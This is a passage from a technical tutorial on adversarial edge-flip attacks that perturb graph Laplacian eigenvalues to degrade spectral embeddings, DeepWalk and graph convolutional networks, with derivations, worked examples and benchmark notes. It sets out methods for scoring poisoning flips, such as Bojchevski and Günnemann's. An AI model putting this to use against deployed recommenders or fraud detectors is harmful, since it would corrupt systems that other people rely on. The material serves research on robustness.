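# Attacks that perturb the eigen-decomposition of the graph Laplacian

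## Graphs, Laplacians and the models under attack

A graph consists of nodes, such as research papers or social-media accounts, and edges that join pairs of nodes, such as citations or follows. Machine-learning methods use graphs to sort papers into fields, recommend products and detect fraud. Many of these methods depend on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that encodes the graph, most often some version of the graph Laplacian, though only some of them compute the eigenvectors explicitly.

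An attacker can exploit this dependence by adding or removing a few edges, chosen for how far they shift the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, to degrade whatever the method learns from the graph. The attacker may need little information about the target model, because the eigenvalues and eigenvectors can be computed from the graph without the model's trained weights.

### From edges to matrices

For a graph with nodes numbered from 1 to n, the adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. In a weighted graph, the edge's weight replaces the 1. The degree matrix D has each node's degree, the number of edges that meet there, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian, or unnormalised Laplacian, is L = D - A.

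What makes L useful is that it measures how much a set of numbers varies along the edges. Attach a number x_i to every node and collect the numbers in a vector x. Then

x^T L x = the sum over all edges (i, j) of (x_i - x_j)²

This identity heads the list of properties that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, proves for L.

An eigenvector of L is a nonzero vector u that satisfies L u = λ u for some number λ, called its eigenvalue. Since L is symmetric, it has an eigen-decomposition L = U Λ U^T, where the columns of U are unit-length, mutually perpendicular eigenvectors and the diagonal of Λ holds the eigenvalues. The list of eigenvalues in increasing order is the spectrum. For a unit-length eigenvector, u^T L u = λ, so each eigenvalue equals the total squared change of its eigenvector across the edges. Eigenvalues therefore cannot be negative, and the smallest is always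 0, because a vector with the same number at every node does not change across any edge.

Nodes with very many edges weigh heavily in L, and two rescaled versions correct for this:

- the normalised Laplacian, L_sym = I - D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2
- the random-walk Laplacian, L_rw = I - D^(-1) A

They have the same eigenvalues. If u is an eigenvector of L_rw, then D^(1/2) u is an eigenvector of L_sym. Both amount to solving L u = λ D u, a generalised eigenvalue problem, with D on the right-hand side where the ordinary problem has nothing. (In terms of A, the same equation reads A u = (1 - λ) D u.)

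Von Luxburg warns that authors have no shared convention and tend to call whichever matrix they use "the" graph Laplacian, so readers have to check which one each paper means. For example, Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022) write L for the normalised version in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*.

### A six-node example

Take two triangles, 1-2-3 and 4-5-6, and join them by a single edge, 3-4. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3 and the rest have degree 2, so the graph Laplacian is

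```
        1    2    3    4    5    6
  1     2   -1   -1    0    0    0
  2    -1    2   -1    0    0    0
  3    -1   -1    3   -1    0    0
  4     0    0   -1    3   -1   -1
  5     0    0    0   -1    2   -1
  6     0    0    0   -1   -1    2
```

Its spectrum is 0, 0.438, 3, 3, 3, 4.562. The normalised Laplacian of the same graph has the spectrum 0, 0.205, 1.167, 1.5, 1.5, 1.629. The first eigenvector of L is constant and carries no information about the edges. The second and the last are more interesting:

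| Eigenvector of L | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (λ = 0.438) | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.261 | -0.261 | -0.465 | -0.465 |
| Last (λ = 4.562) | 0.185 | 0.185 | -0.657 | 0.657 | -0.185 | -0.185 |

The second eigenvector is positive on one triangle and negative on the other, so its signs alone recover the two clusters. The second eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian gives the same split, with entries 0.445, 0.445 and 0.322 on one triangle and their negatives on the other.

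There is a general reason for this. Finding the best way to cut a graph into two groups of similar size with few edges between them is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known. The exact problem marks the groups with a vector whose entries can take only two values. Von Luxburg shows that if the entries may take any real values, the best vector is the second eigenvector of L. Rounding each entry to its sign turns this vector back into a cut, but that cut is not guaranteed to be close to the best one. On certain ladder-shaped graphs, the best cut severs 2 edges, while the cut from the second eigenvector severs a number that grows with the length of the ladder.

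The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components, the separate pieces with no edge between them. Deleting the edge 3-4 changes the spectrum of L to 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3. The second eigenvalue, known as the algebraic connectivity or Fiedler value, drops from 0.438 to 0. A low value generally indicates a nearly disconnected graph.

Eigenvectors at the top of the spectrum take sharply different values on connected nodes. Lin and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the low end on a well-known graph of friendships in a karate club. They recovered the links within close-knit groups when they rebuilt the graph's edges from only the low end of the spectrum, and the links between groups when they used the high end. In the six-node graph, edge 3-4 is one of seven edges but accounts for 62% of the second-smallest eigenvalue (0.272 of 0.438) and 38% of the largest.

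The eigenvalue 3 occurs three times, so any three perpendicular unit vectors in its eigenspace can serve as eigenvectors, and the choice of individual vectors is arbitrary.

### Three kinds of victim

These attacks affect spectral embedding most directly. A node embedding is a short vector of numbers that represents a node's place in the graph. Spectral embedding computes the first k eigenvectors, puts them side by side as columns, and takes row i as the vector for node i. A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means then groups the rows. With k = 2 in the example, nodes 1 and 2 land on the same point, node 3 lies near them, and the other triangle lies on the opposite side of zero. If an attacker changes the eigenvectors, the points move. Graph transformers, a newer family of models, are vulnerable in the same way when they use eigenvector entries as positional encodings, which are numbers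 that represent a node's position in the graph.

Random-walk embeddings depend on the eigenvectors less visibly. The best known, DeepWalk (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014), adapts a method for learning word vectors. It starts several random walks of a set length at every node, and each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. It then treats the walks as sentences and the nodes as words. A model called skip-gram adjusts each node's vector to predict the nodes that appear within a few steps of it, so nodes with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

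The matrix of step probabilities in that procedure is D^(-1) A, which equals I - L_rw. It therefore has the same eigenvectors as the random-walk Laplacian, and each Laplacian eigenvalue λ becomes 1 - λ, although the procedure never uses a Laplacian explicitly. Clusters are places that a walk is slow to leave. In the six-node graph, a long-running walk in the first triangle crosses to the second at its next step with probability 1/7. In *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017) made the link exact by showing that DeepWalk implicitly factorises a matrix tied to the normalised Laplacian.

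The third victim is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, a neural network that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, derived from the idea of a graph filter. Let x hold one value per node, for instance a 1 for every paper that contains a certain word. With U and Λ now taken from the normalised Laplacian, a graph filter computes

U g(Λ) U^T x

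In the filter U g(Λ) U^T x, U^T x gives the coefficient of x on each eigenvector, g(Λ) multiplies each coefficient by a number that depends on the corresponding eigenvalue, and U converts the results back into values on nodes. If g is small for large eigenvalues, the filter smooths x along the edges.

Computing U is expensive on a large graph, and most of Kipf and Welling's derivation goes into getting rid of it. They first replace g by a polynomial of degree K (a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, which suit this kind of approximation). Since (U Λ U^T)^k = U Λ^k U^T, a polynomial in Λ turns into the same polynomial in the Laplacian itself, and U drops out. The value at a node then depends only on nodes at most K steps away. Next they set K = 1 and take the largest eigenvalue to be about 2, which leaves

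θ_0 x - θ_1 D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2) x

with two parameters to learn. Tying them together as θ = θ_0 = -θ_1 gives θ (I + D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2)) x. Apart from θ, this filter multiplies the part of x that lies along an eigenvector by 2 - λ, a number between 0 and 2, and stacking many such layers could make values explode or vanish. Kipf and Welling's remedy is to add an edge from every node to itself before normalising. Write Ã = A + I and let D̃ be its degree matrix. One GCN layer is then

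H_next = σ( D̃^(-1/2) Ã D̃^(-1/2) H W )

where H holds the current features of all nodes, W holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Their standard model stacks two of these layers.

On the six-node graph, the matrix D̃^(-1/2) Ã D̃^(-1/2) has the eigenvalues 1, 0.860, 0.167, 0, 0 and -0.194. The pattern that separates the triangles is multiplied by 0.860, so it stays almost intact. Any difference between nodes 1 and 2 disappears, because with the added self-edges both nodes average over the same three nodes. These multipliers depend on the edges and not on the weights W, so an attacker who shifts them interferes with the GCN without changing, or even seeing, W.

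### What the attacker knows and may change

False edges are easy to make in many of the places where people use these models. Spammers build link farms, groups of web pages created to link to another page and raise its rank in search results. In a Sybil attack, one person operates many fake identities. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, mention both, along with fake followers on social networks. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, add bots that follow carefully chosen accounts to mislead a recommendation system. An attacker could also alter node features or add nodes, but most of the research concerns edge flips, which add an absent edge or remove an existing one.

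An evasion attack changes the graph on which a model makes predictions, after the model has been trained on the clean graph and its weights are fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training. Poisoning is the harder problem because every candidate change leads to a different trained model. Bojchevski and Günnemann write it as two nested problems, in which the attacker chooses the graph that maximises the embedding's loss, given that training will choose the embedding that minimises that loss on the new graph. Attacks on DeepWalk are normally poisoning attacks, because DeepWalk learns new vectors from each graph it receives.

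Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. Chang and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker sees everything, including the model's parameters. A practical white-box attacker sees everything except the parameters. A restricted black-box attacker has the graph, the node features and some general knowledge of the model, but no parameters, labels or predictions. Lin and colleagues use "black-box" more loosely, to include attacks that query the victim's output scores. Bojchevski and Günnemann assume an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the model, to study the worst case, but Chang and colleagues classify the same attack as restricted black-box.

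Attacks also differ in their goal. A general attack is meant to degrade the embeddings or predictions across the whole graph. A targeted attack is meant to change a particular result, such as making the model misclassify one node or making one product look more attractive to one customer. In the product case, Bojchevski and Günnemann forbid the attacker to flip the customer-product pair itself, so all the changes have to be elsewhere in the graph.

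Finally, a budget limits the number of flips, on the reasoning that a large change would be easy to notice. Bojchevski and Günnemann allow f flips, which alter 2f entries of A because every edge appears there twice. For attacks on a single node, they set f to the node's degree plus three. Lin and colleagues set the budget as a share of the edges, 5% in their main comparison. The six-node graph has only 15 possible flips, 7 removals and 8 additions, which is few enough to try them all. A graph with 2,708 nodes has about 3.7 million, and the time needed for a full eigen-decomposition grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

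### The benchmark graphs

Three graphs recur in the experiments. Cora is a citation network of computer science papers in seven topics. Its node features record which of 1,433 words each paper contains. CiteSeer is another citation network, with six topics and 3,703 words. PolBlogs is a network of links between American political blogs from around the 2004 election. The blogs fall into two classes and have no node features.

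The same dataset name can refer to several different graphs. Many attack papers, including *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021), keep only the largest connected component. The table gives the published node and edge counts.

| Source | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kipf and Welling | 2,708 / 5,429 | 3,327 / 4,732 | not used |
| Lin and colleagues | 2,708 / 5,278 | 3,312 / 4,536 | 1,490 / 16,715 |
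| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 2,810 / 15,962 | 2,110 / 7,336 | 1,222 / 33,428 |
| *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* | 2,485 / 5,069 | 2,110 / 3,668 | not used |

Bojchevski and Günnemann count every edge in both directions, which doubles their edge counts. They list 15,962 edges for Cora but equate 250 flips with 3.1% of its edges, which fits a total of 7,981. They also use a different extract of Cora, which other authors call Cora ML, and papers disagree on its edge count. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) lists the same 2,810 nodes but 9,386 edges.

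Trimming matters more for attacks on the spectrum than it might for other work. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019) reports 78 connected components in the full Cora graph and 438 in CiteSeer, so their Laplacians have 78 and 438 zero eigenvalues, whereas a trimmed graph's Laplacian has one. Isolated nodes also cause a problem, because computing D^(-1/2) would require dividing by zero. PolBlogs seems to have hundreds of them, since the two versions in the table differ by 268 blogs but only one edge. *GraCo* (Joly, 2026), a toolkit for shrinking graphs, trims to the largest component by default.

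*Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that Cora contains 32 duplicate papers and CiteSeer 161, and that the word features of 42% of Cora's papers and 62% of CiteSeer's include the paper's own label. That flaw affects accuracy with or without an attack. The version of a dataset also changes how many flips an attack can make. A 5% budget on "Cora" allows 253 flips on the 2,485-node graph, 263 on the graph Lin and colleagues use, and 399 on Bojchevski and Günnemann's.

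## Estimating how an edge change moves eigenvalues and eigenvectors

Recomputing the spectrum for each of the 3.7 million possible edge flips on a graph the size of Cora would take too long, so spectral attacks need a fast way to estimate the effect of each flip. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2018) derived such an estimate in *High-order Proximity Preserved Embedding For Dynamic Networks* to update node embeddings as a network gains and loses edges, without recomputing them each time. The central step of their method, DHPE, applies to the Laplacian with little change, although DHPE is not an attack and tracks a different matrix.

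### Updating the embedding of a changing network

DHPE measures the closeness of two nodes by the Katz index, which counts all the walks between them and gives a walk of length k the weight β^k. For all pairs of nodes at once, the index is the matrix

S = βA + β²A² + β³A³ + ... = (I - βA)^(-1) βA

The sum converges only if β is small enough. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.8 divided by the largest absolute eigenvalue of A. The embedding consists of the top d singular vectors of S, each multiplied by the square root of its singular value.

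Computing S directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by writing M_a = I - βA and M_b = βA. The eigenvectors of S then solve

M_b x = λ M_a x

which is a generalised eigenvalue problem whose two matrices are as sparse as the graph. Because S is symmetric, its singular values are the absolute values of these λ, and its singular vectors are the same x up to sign.

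Now let some edges change, so that A becomes A + ΔA. Then M_a changes by -βΔA and M_b by βΔA, and the new eigenvalue and eigenvector satisfy

(M_b + ΔM_b)(x + Δx) = (λ + Δλ)(M_a + ΔM_a)(x + Δx)

Multiplying this out gives the old equation, which cancels, plus terms with one, two or three Δ's. Zhu and colleagues drop every term with more than one Δ, on the grounds that a product of small changes is negligible. That leaves

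M_b Δx + ΔM_b x = λ M_a Δx + λ ΔM_a x + Δλ M_a x

The unknown Δx is still in the way. But M_a and M_b are symmetric, so x^T M_b = λ x^T M_a, and multiplying everything by x^T from the left makes the two Δx terms equal. They cancel, and

Δλ = (x^T ΔM_b x - λ x^T ΔM_a x) / (x^T M_a x)

Everything on the right-hand side is known before the change. For a single edge flip between nodes i and j, the numerator is 2βw(1 + λ) x_i x_j, where w is +1 for adding the edge and -1 for removing it. So the estimate needs only the entries x_i and x_j, plus a denominator that is the same for every candidate edge.

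Zhu and colleagues assume that the change Δx in each of the top d eigenvectors is a linear combination of the others. They substitute this into the full equation and solve d - 1 linear equations for the coefficients. The assumption keeps the computation small, but it also confines the updated eigenvectors to the space spanned by the old ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested DHPE on three networks with timestamped edges: interactions on the Math Overflow website (13,586 nodes), connections between the networks that make up the Internet (32,077 nodes) and YouTube friendships (about a million nodes). They computed a 100-dimensional embedding from the early edges, added the next edges in ten batches, and then recommended future contacts for 1,000 nodes. The table gives the mean average precision of the top ten recommendations, which is higher when correct recommendations are ranked nearer the top.

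| Network | Never updated | DHPE | Recomputed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math Overflow | 0.140 | 0.175 | 0.186 |
| Internet | 0.071 | 0.104 | 0.117 |
| YouTube | 0.073 | 0.084 | 0.091 |

The updates recovered 62% to 76% of the precision that the stale embedding had lost. They ran more than 100 times faster than recomputation on the Internet graph when the embedding had fewer than 100 dimensions. A batch on Math Overflow held about 4,000 edges, or 3.6% of the starting network, which is close to the perturbation budgets used in attack papers.

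### The edge-flip formulas for the Laplacian

The derivation above uses only the symmetry of the two matrices, so any other symmetric pair can take their place. Let b be the vector with 1 at node i, -1 at node j and 0 elsewhere. Flipping the edge (i, j) changes the graph Laplacian by

ΔL = w b b^T

because the flip alters two degrees on the diagonal and two entries off it. For any vector u, u^T ΔL u = w(u_i - u_j)².

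For the ordinary problem L u = λ u, put L in place of M_b and the identity matrix in place of M_a. The identity does not change, and a unit-length u makes the denominator 1, so

Δλ ≈ w(u_i - u_j)²

For the normalised Laplacian, solve L u = λ D u and scale u so that u^T D u = 1. This time D takes the place of M_a, and the flip changes it by w at nodes i and j. Therefore

Δλ ≈ w[(u_i - u_j)² - λ(u_i² + u_j²)]

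In terms of the adjacency matrix, where each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 - λ, the change has the opposite sign and is w[2u_i u_j - (1 - λ)(u_i² + u_j²)]. Bojchevski and Günnemann derive this form and use it to score candidate flips.

Since u^T D u = 1, u_i² cannot exceed 1/d_i, where d_i is the degree of node i, so the estimated change is at most 2/d_i + 2/d_j. A flip between two nodes of degree 100 can therefore shift a normalised eigenvalue by at most 0.04, to first order. The unnormalised formula has no comparable bound that shrinks as the degrees grow. The extra term also means that a flip can change an eigenvalue through the degrees alone. *Unfolded Laplacian Spectral Embedding* (Ezoe, Matsumoto and Hisano, 2026) describes a related problem in networks that change over time, where normalised-Laplacian embeddings can drift because the degrees vary, even for a node whose own pattern of connections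 stays the same.

Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019), in *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, trace the theory behind these estimates to Rayleigh in the nineteenth century. They prove that the first-order term is the exact derivative of the eigenvalue, provided that the eigenvalue is simple (occurs only once) and the matrix varies smoothly. However, an edge flip changes the edge's weight from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, in a single step, and the derivative gives the rate of change only at the starting weight.

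### The six-node graph again

For the two triangles joined by the edge 3-4, the second eigenvalue is 0.438 for L and 0.205 for the normalised Laplacian. The table compares the estimated value after a flip with the exact one.

| Flip | L, estimate | L, exact | Normalised, estimate | Normalised, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1-6 | 1.302 | 1 | 0.560 | 0.423 |
| Add 1-4 | 0.965 | 0.764 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
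| Remove 1-2 | 0.438 | 0.438 | 0.245 | 0.263 |
| Remove 3-4 | 0.166 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |

In the first row, nodes 1 and 6 have the entries 0.465 and -0.465 in the second eigenvector of L, so the estimated change is 0.929² = 0.864. The true change is 0.562, so the error is large, but an attacker mostly needs the ranking of the possible edge additions. By symmetry, the eight possible additions fall into two groups of four, one equivalent to 1-6 and the other to 1-4, and the estimate ranks the two groups correctly for both Laplacians.

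Removing edge 1-2 leaves the second eigenvalue of L unchanged because nodes 1 and 2 have equal entries in u. Then b^T u = 0, so ΔL u = 0 and u remains an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Bueno, Furtado and Pérez (2026), in *Eigenspaces of Preserved Graph Laplacian Eigenvalues under Positive Edge-Weight Addition*, credit this principle to Merris and extend it to several edges at once. They also prove a converse for the second eigenvalue. If adding edges leaves it unchanged, every eigenvector it has afterwards was already one of its eigenvectors before, with equal entries at the ends of each added edge. So when the second eigenvalue is simple, adding an edge between nodes with different entries in its eigenvector always raises it. A higher eigenvalue can also remain in the spectrum because the change moves another eigenvalue to the same value, but Bueno and colleagues show that this requires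 exceptional edge weights.

Removing edge 1-2 does raise the normalised eigenvalue. It lowers the degrees of nodes 1 and 2, so the first triangle has less weight, while the link between the triangles is as strong as before.

In the L columns of the table, no estimate is below the exact value, and there is a reason for this. Consider all unit vectors x whose entries sum to zero. The second eigenvalue of L is the smallest value of x^T L x, the Rayleigh quotient, over these vectors, and the second eigenvector attains it. After a flip, the old eigenvector u still has unit length and still sums to zero, so it remains a candidate in the new minimisation. Its value there is

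u^T (L + ΔL) u = λ + w(u_i - u_j)²

which is the first-order estimate. The true minimum cannot be larger than the value at one candidate, so the estimate can only be too high. The argument covers additions, removals and any mixture of them. A removal therefore weakens the graph's connectivity at least as much as the formula predicts, and an addition strengthens it at most as much. The largest eigenvalue is a maximum instead, so for it the estimate can only be too low: adding 1-6 raises it from 4.562 to 5, against an estimate of 4.698.

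The normalised estimate has no such guarantee, and it is too low when edge 1-2 is removed. Flipping an edge also changes D, which changes both the denominator of the quotient and the condition that the candidate vectors must meet. Keeping the changed denominator improves the estimate in the first row of the table. The quotient (0.205 + 0.396) / (1 + 0.198) is 0.502, which is closer to the exact value of 0.423 than the first-order estimate of 0.560, and computing it needs no extra information.

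Errors can partly cancel as the attacker makes more flips. Adding both 1-6 and 2-5 produces a triangular prism, whose second eigenvalue is 2, while adding the two estimated gains to the original eigenvalue gives 2.166. The first flip raised the eigenvalue by much less than the estimated 0.864, but the second raised it by 1.

### Eigenvectors and the role of the eigengap

An eigenvector has no room to grow, because its length is fixed, so a flip can only rotate it towards the other eigenvectors. To first order, the new k-th eigenvector is

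u_k' ≈ u_k + the sum over m ≠ k of [ u_m^T ΔL u_k / (λ_k - λ_m) ] u_m

and for an edge flip, the numerator is w(u_mi - u_mj)(u_ki - u_kj), where u_mi is the entry of the m-th eigenvector at node i. Two eigenvectors mix strongly if both differ across the flipped edge and their eigenvalues are close together.

In the example, adding edge 1-6 rotates the second eigenvector by 17 degrees. The entries for nodes 1 and 2, which were both 0.465, become 0.289 and 0.577. The first-order formula, rescaled to unit length, gives 0.251 and 0.591, and the whole estimated vector is about 3 degrees from the true one. The formula estimates the eigenvector's direction rather well here, although its estimate of the eigenvalue was not good.

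That accuracy depends on having all the eigenvectors. If the sum includes only the first two, similar to DHPE's restriction to the top d, the formula predicts no rotation, because the first eigenvector is constant and has no difference across any edge, which makes its coefficient zero.

The eigengap also controls the error in the eigenvalue. The next term in the expansion is

the sum over m ≠ k of (u_m^T ΔL u_k)² / (λ_k - λ_m)

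For the second eigenvalue, every nonzero contribution to the second-order term has a negative denominator, which also explains why the first-order estimate is too high. Adding edge 1-6 gives a second-order term of -0.366 and an improved estimate of 0.936.

### Bounds that hold for any flip

Estimates can fail, so it is useful to bound how far eigenvalues and eigenvectors can move. For eigenvalues, Weyl's inequality gives such a bound. If both spectra are sorted, no eigenvalue moves further than the norm of the change, here its largest absolute eigenvalue. For one edge flip on L, that norm is 2. The flip also changes the sum of the eigenvalues by exactly 2 and never moves any two of them in opposite directions. Adding an edge therefore raises the eigenvalues by a total of 2, and the eigenvectors determine how that total is divided among them. When the attacker adds 1-6, the second eigenvalue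 rises by 0.562, one of the three eigenvalues at 3 rises by 1, and the largest rises by 0.438. The first-order estimates also add up to 2, because the eigenvectors form a complete perpendicular set.

Eigenvectors have no comparable bound without a condition on the gap. The standard result, which Davis and Kahan published in 1970, concerns the space that a group of eigenvectors spans. The sine of the largest angle between the old and the new space is at most

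‖ΔL‖ / δ

where δ is the distance between the group's old eigenvalues and the new eigenvalues outside the group. Its weakness is that δ requires the changed spectrum, which an attacker scoring candidates does not have. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, replaced δ with the gap in the original spectrum. The price is a factor of two, as in the version that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) quotes: 2‖ΔL‖ / gap. *Filtered Quantum Phase Estimation* (2025) uses Weyl's inequality for the same purpose and gets 1 / (gap/‖ΔL‖ - 1).

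All three bounds are loose on the six-node graph. The gap between the first two eigenvalues and the rest of the spectrum is 3 - 0.438 = 2.562. Adding edge 1-6 rotates the space spanned by the first two eigenvectors by an angle whose sine is 0.29. The classical bound on this sine is 0.78, Yu and colleagues' is 1.56, and the version with Weyl's inequality is 3.56. The last two give no information, because a sine cannot exceed 1. Yu and colleagues' bound is informative for a single edge flip on L only if the gap is larger than 4.

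Some of this pessimism is unavoidable because the classical bound is sharp, so it cannot be improved for every matrix. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) notes this and derives a better bound for changes that are uncorrelated with the original matrix. Random noise in a graph may meet that condition, but an attacker picks edges because they line up with the eigenvectors. A small rotation of the eigenvectors also does not guarantee a small effect on whatever uses them. *Movement Stability of D-Optimal Sensor Placement Under Projector Perturbations* (2026) applies the Davis-Kahan theorem to the low end of a graph Laplacian's spectrum to choose nodes for sensors. It finds that the size of the change and the eigengap alone cannot guarantee that the chosen nodes move less and less as the change shrinks to zero.

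### Small gaps and repeated eigenvalues

Large graphs normally have small gaps between eigenvalues. The normalised Laplacian of the 2,485-node version of Cora has 2,485 eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so the average gap is at most 0.0008. With a gap of that size and a numerator of 0.01, the coefficient in the eigenvector formula would be above 12, which is far too large for a correction to a vector of length 1. The terms dropped in the derivation are then larger than the ones kept.

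If two eigenvalues coincide, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. Greenbaum and colleagues show with small non-symmetric matrices that a repeated eigenvalue may have no derivative. In a symmetric matrix such as the Laplacian, a repeated eigenvalue still splits along smooth paths. But the starting eigenvectors of those paths depend on the change, so a numerical solver given only the original graph cannot determine which ones to return.

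The six-node graph has the eigenvalue 3 three times. Adding 1-6 moves one copy to 4 and leaves the other two at 3, consistent with Bueno and colleagues' result that a single added edge can remove at most one dimension from an eigenspace. The estimated shifts w(u_i - u_j)² depend on which eigenvectors the solver returns. The squared differences across the new edge add up to 1 for any three perpendicular unit eigenvectors, but the split depends on the arbitrary choice of vectors. One solver's output could give the correct estimates of 3, 3 and 4, while another's could give 3.33 three times. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025), a lecture text, prescribes degenerate perturbation theory for such cases. Here, the three eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix Q, and the estimated shifts are the eigenvalues of the small matrix Q^T ΔL Q, which are 0, 0 and 1 for any choice of Q.

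An edge change moves the space spanned by eigenvectors with close eigenvalues less than it moves the individual eigenvectors, because mixing these eigenvectors with one another leaves the space unchanged. K-means on a spectral embedding depends only on distances between rows, which stay the same when the columns are rotated in this way. Graph transformers that read individual eigenvector entries are sensitive to these rotations, and some attacks exploit this.

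### How accurate first-order updates are

Recent work on changing networks has measured these weaknesses and found ways to reduce them. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025), which estimates how a power-line failure shifts the eigenvalues of a grid model, divides the failure into m small steps and updates the eigenvectors after each one. The bound on the total error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The method also works on the six-node graph, where adding edge 1-6 in two halves, with an exact eigenvector computed in between, lowers the estimate from 1.302 to 1.141.

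*Subspace Projection Methods for Fast Spectral Embeddings of Evolving Graphs* (Eini, Karaaslanli and colleagues, 2026) finds the coefficients by solving a small eigenvalue problem instead of setting them by formula. The method projects the new matrix onto the space spanned by the old eigenvectors and the directions in which the change pushes them, then solves the projected problem exactly. On the six-node graph, projecting onto just the second eigenvector and b gives 1.006 for the second eigenvalue after adding edge 1-6, when the true value is 1. An attacker could therefore screen every candidate with the first-order formula and re-score a shortlist with this method.

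Eini and colleagues compared their method with two first-order methods on eight networks, tracking the 64 leading eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. One, TRIP, combines only the tracked eigenvectors, as DHPE does. The other, residual modes, adds a rough correction for the untracked eigenvectors. Projecting onto the same space that residual modes uses gave more accurate eigenvectors than either first-order method, so part of the first-order error comes from the coefficients rather than from missing directions.

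As a practical test, they used the estimated eigenvectors to pick out the 100 most central nodes in a network of 11,631. TRIP found 91.0% of the right ones, residual modes 91.8%, projection onto the same space 95.1%, and projection with added information about new nodes 99.3%. But this network grew only by gaining nodes. Eini and colleagues prove that links among new nodes do not affect first-order estimates, and that the estimated eigenvalues change only if an edge between old nodes changes. The terms that would update TRIP's eigenvectors are also zero when no such edge changes, so its 91.0% is the score of an embedding that was never updated. The four networks with timestamped edges also gained edges between old nodes, so they are closer to an attacker's edge flips. Projection beat both first-order methods on these networks too.

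TIMERS was the most accurate method overall. It recomputes the eigenvectors from scratch whenever its estimate of the accumulated error passes a threshold, and it took about as long as recomputing them at every step.

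## Poisoning random-walk embeddings

In a September 2018 preprint, Bojchevski and Günnemann used the first-order formula for one edge flip to build a poisoning attack on DeepWalk. A month later, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked the same family of embeddings in *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, with link prediction as their test case.

Written out, the attacker's two nested problems are:

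choose A' to maximise Loss(A', Z*), where Z* is the embedding Z that minimises Loss(A', Z)

Here A' may differ from A by at most f edge flips. An attacker can't follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, as attacks on image classifiers usually do, because DeepWalk learns from sampled walks and the sampling step has no derivative with respect to the entries of A. A single flip changes which walks are possible, and therefore the whole training corpus. Rerunning DeepWalk for each of the millions of possible flips is also infeasible.

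### DeepWalk as matrix factorisation

The attack avoids sampling by using a result of Qiu and colleagues. Count how often nodes i and j occur within T steps of each other in the walks, and divide by the count expected if the two nodes in each pair were independent. As the walks get longer, this ratio approaches entry (i, j) of the matrix

(vol / T) (P + P² + ... + P^T) D^(-1)

where P = D^(-1) A holds the step probabilities and vol is the sum of all degrees. DeepWalk's skip-gram model also contrasts each observed pair with b random pairs, which divides the matrix by b. Call the result M. Qiu and colleagues show that skip-gram implicitly factorises the logarithm of M, taken entry by entry. Their proof needs a connected graph that is not bipartite, meaning that its nodes do not split into two groups with every edge running between the groups.

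Many entries of M are zero and have no logarithm, so the usual fix is to raise every entry below 1 to 1 first:

M̂ = log(max(M, 1))

The embedding then comes from the K largest singular values of M̂ and their vectors, scaled as in DHPE.

For the two triangles joined by edge 3-4, with T = 2 and b = 1, nodes 1 and 2 co-occur 2.33 times as often as they would by chance. Nodes 3 and 4 co-occur only 0.78 times as often, although they share an edge. Every entry of M between the triangles is below 1, so the corresponding entries of M̂ are zero, which leaves two identical diagonal blocks. The singular values of M̂ are 1.620, 0.470 and 0.359, each occurring twice. With K = 2, the embedding keeps the largest singular value from each block and can put each triangle on its own axis.

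The discarded singular values measure what the embedding fails to reproduce. The smallest possible error of a rank-K approximation is

Loss = √(σ²_(K+1) + σ²_(K+2) + ... + σ²_n)

which is 0.837 in the example. Z does not occur in this expression, because the formula already assumes the best embedding. The two nested problems have become one: choose the flips that put the most weight into the discarded singular values.

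The theory linking this factorisation to DeepWalk assumes infinitely long walks and enough dimensions to fit every pair of nodes separately, so Bojchevski and Günnemann slightly overstate the link when they call the two equivalent. Qiu and colleagues also found that factorising M̂ directly gave relative improvements of up to 50% over DeepWalk and a related method, LINE. This makes it important that Bojchevski and Günnemann also evaluated their attack on embeddings from real random walks.

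### Scoring one edge flip

The new loss still requires a singular value decomposition for each candidate. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried two ways around this.

The first method holds the singular vectors of M̂ fixed and estimates each new singular value as the absolute value of u_p^T (M̂ + ΔM̂) u_p, which makes the loss differentiable. The error in the estimated loss is provably at most the Frobenius norm of ΔM̂ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), but this guarantee is weak, because guessing that the loss does not change would satisfy the same bound. The method also needs a dense n × n matrix, and its gradient describes an infinitesimal change to an edge, whereas the attacker must add or remove a whole edge.

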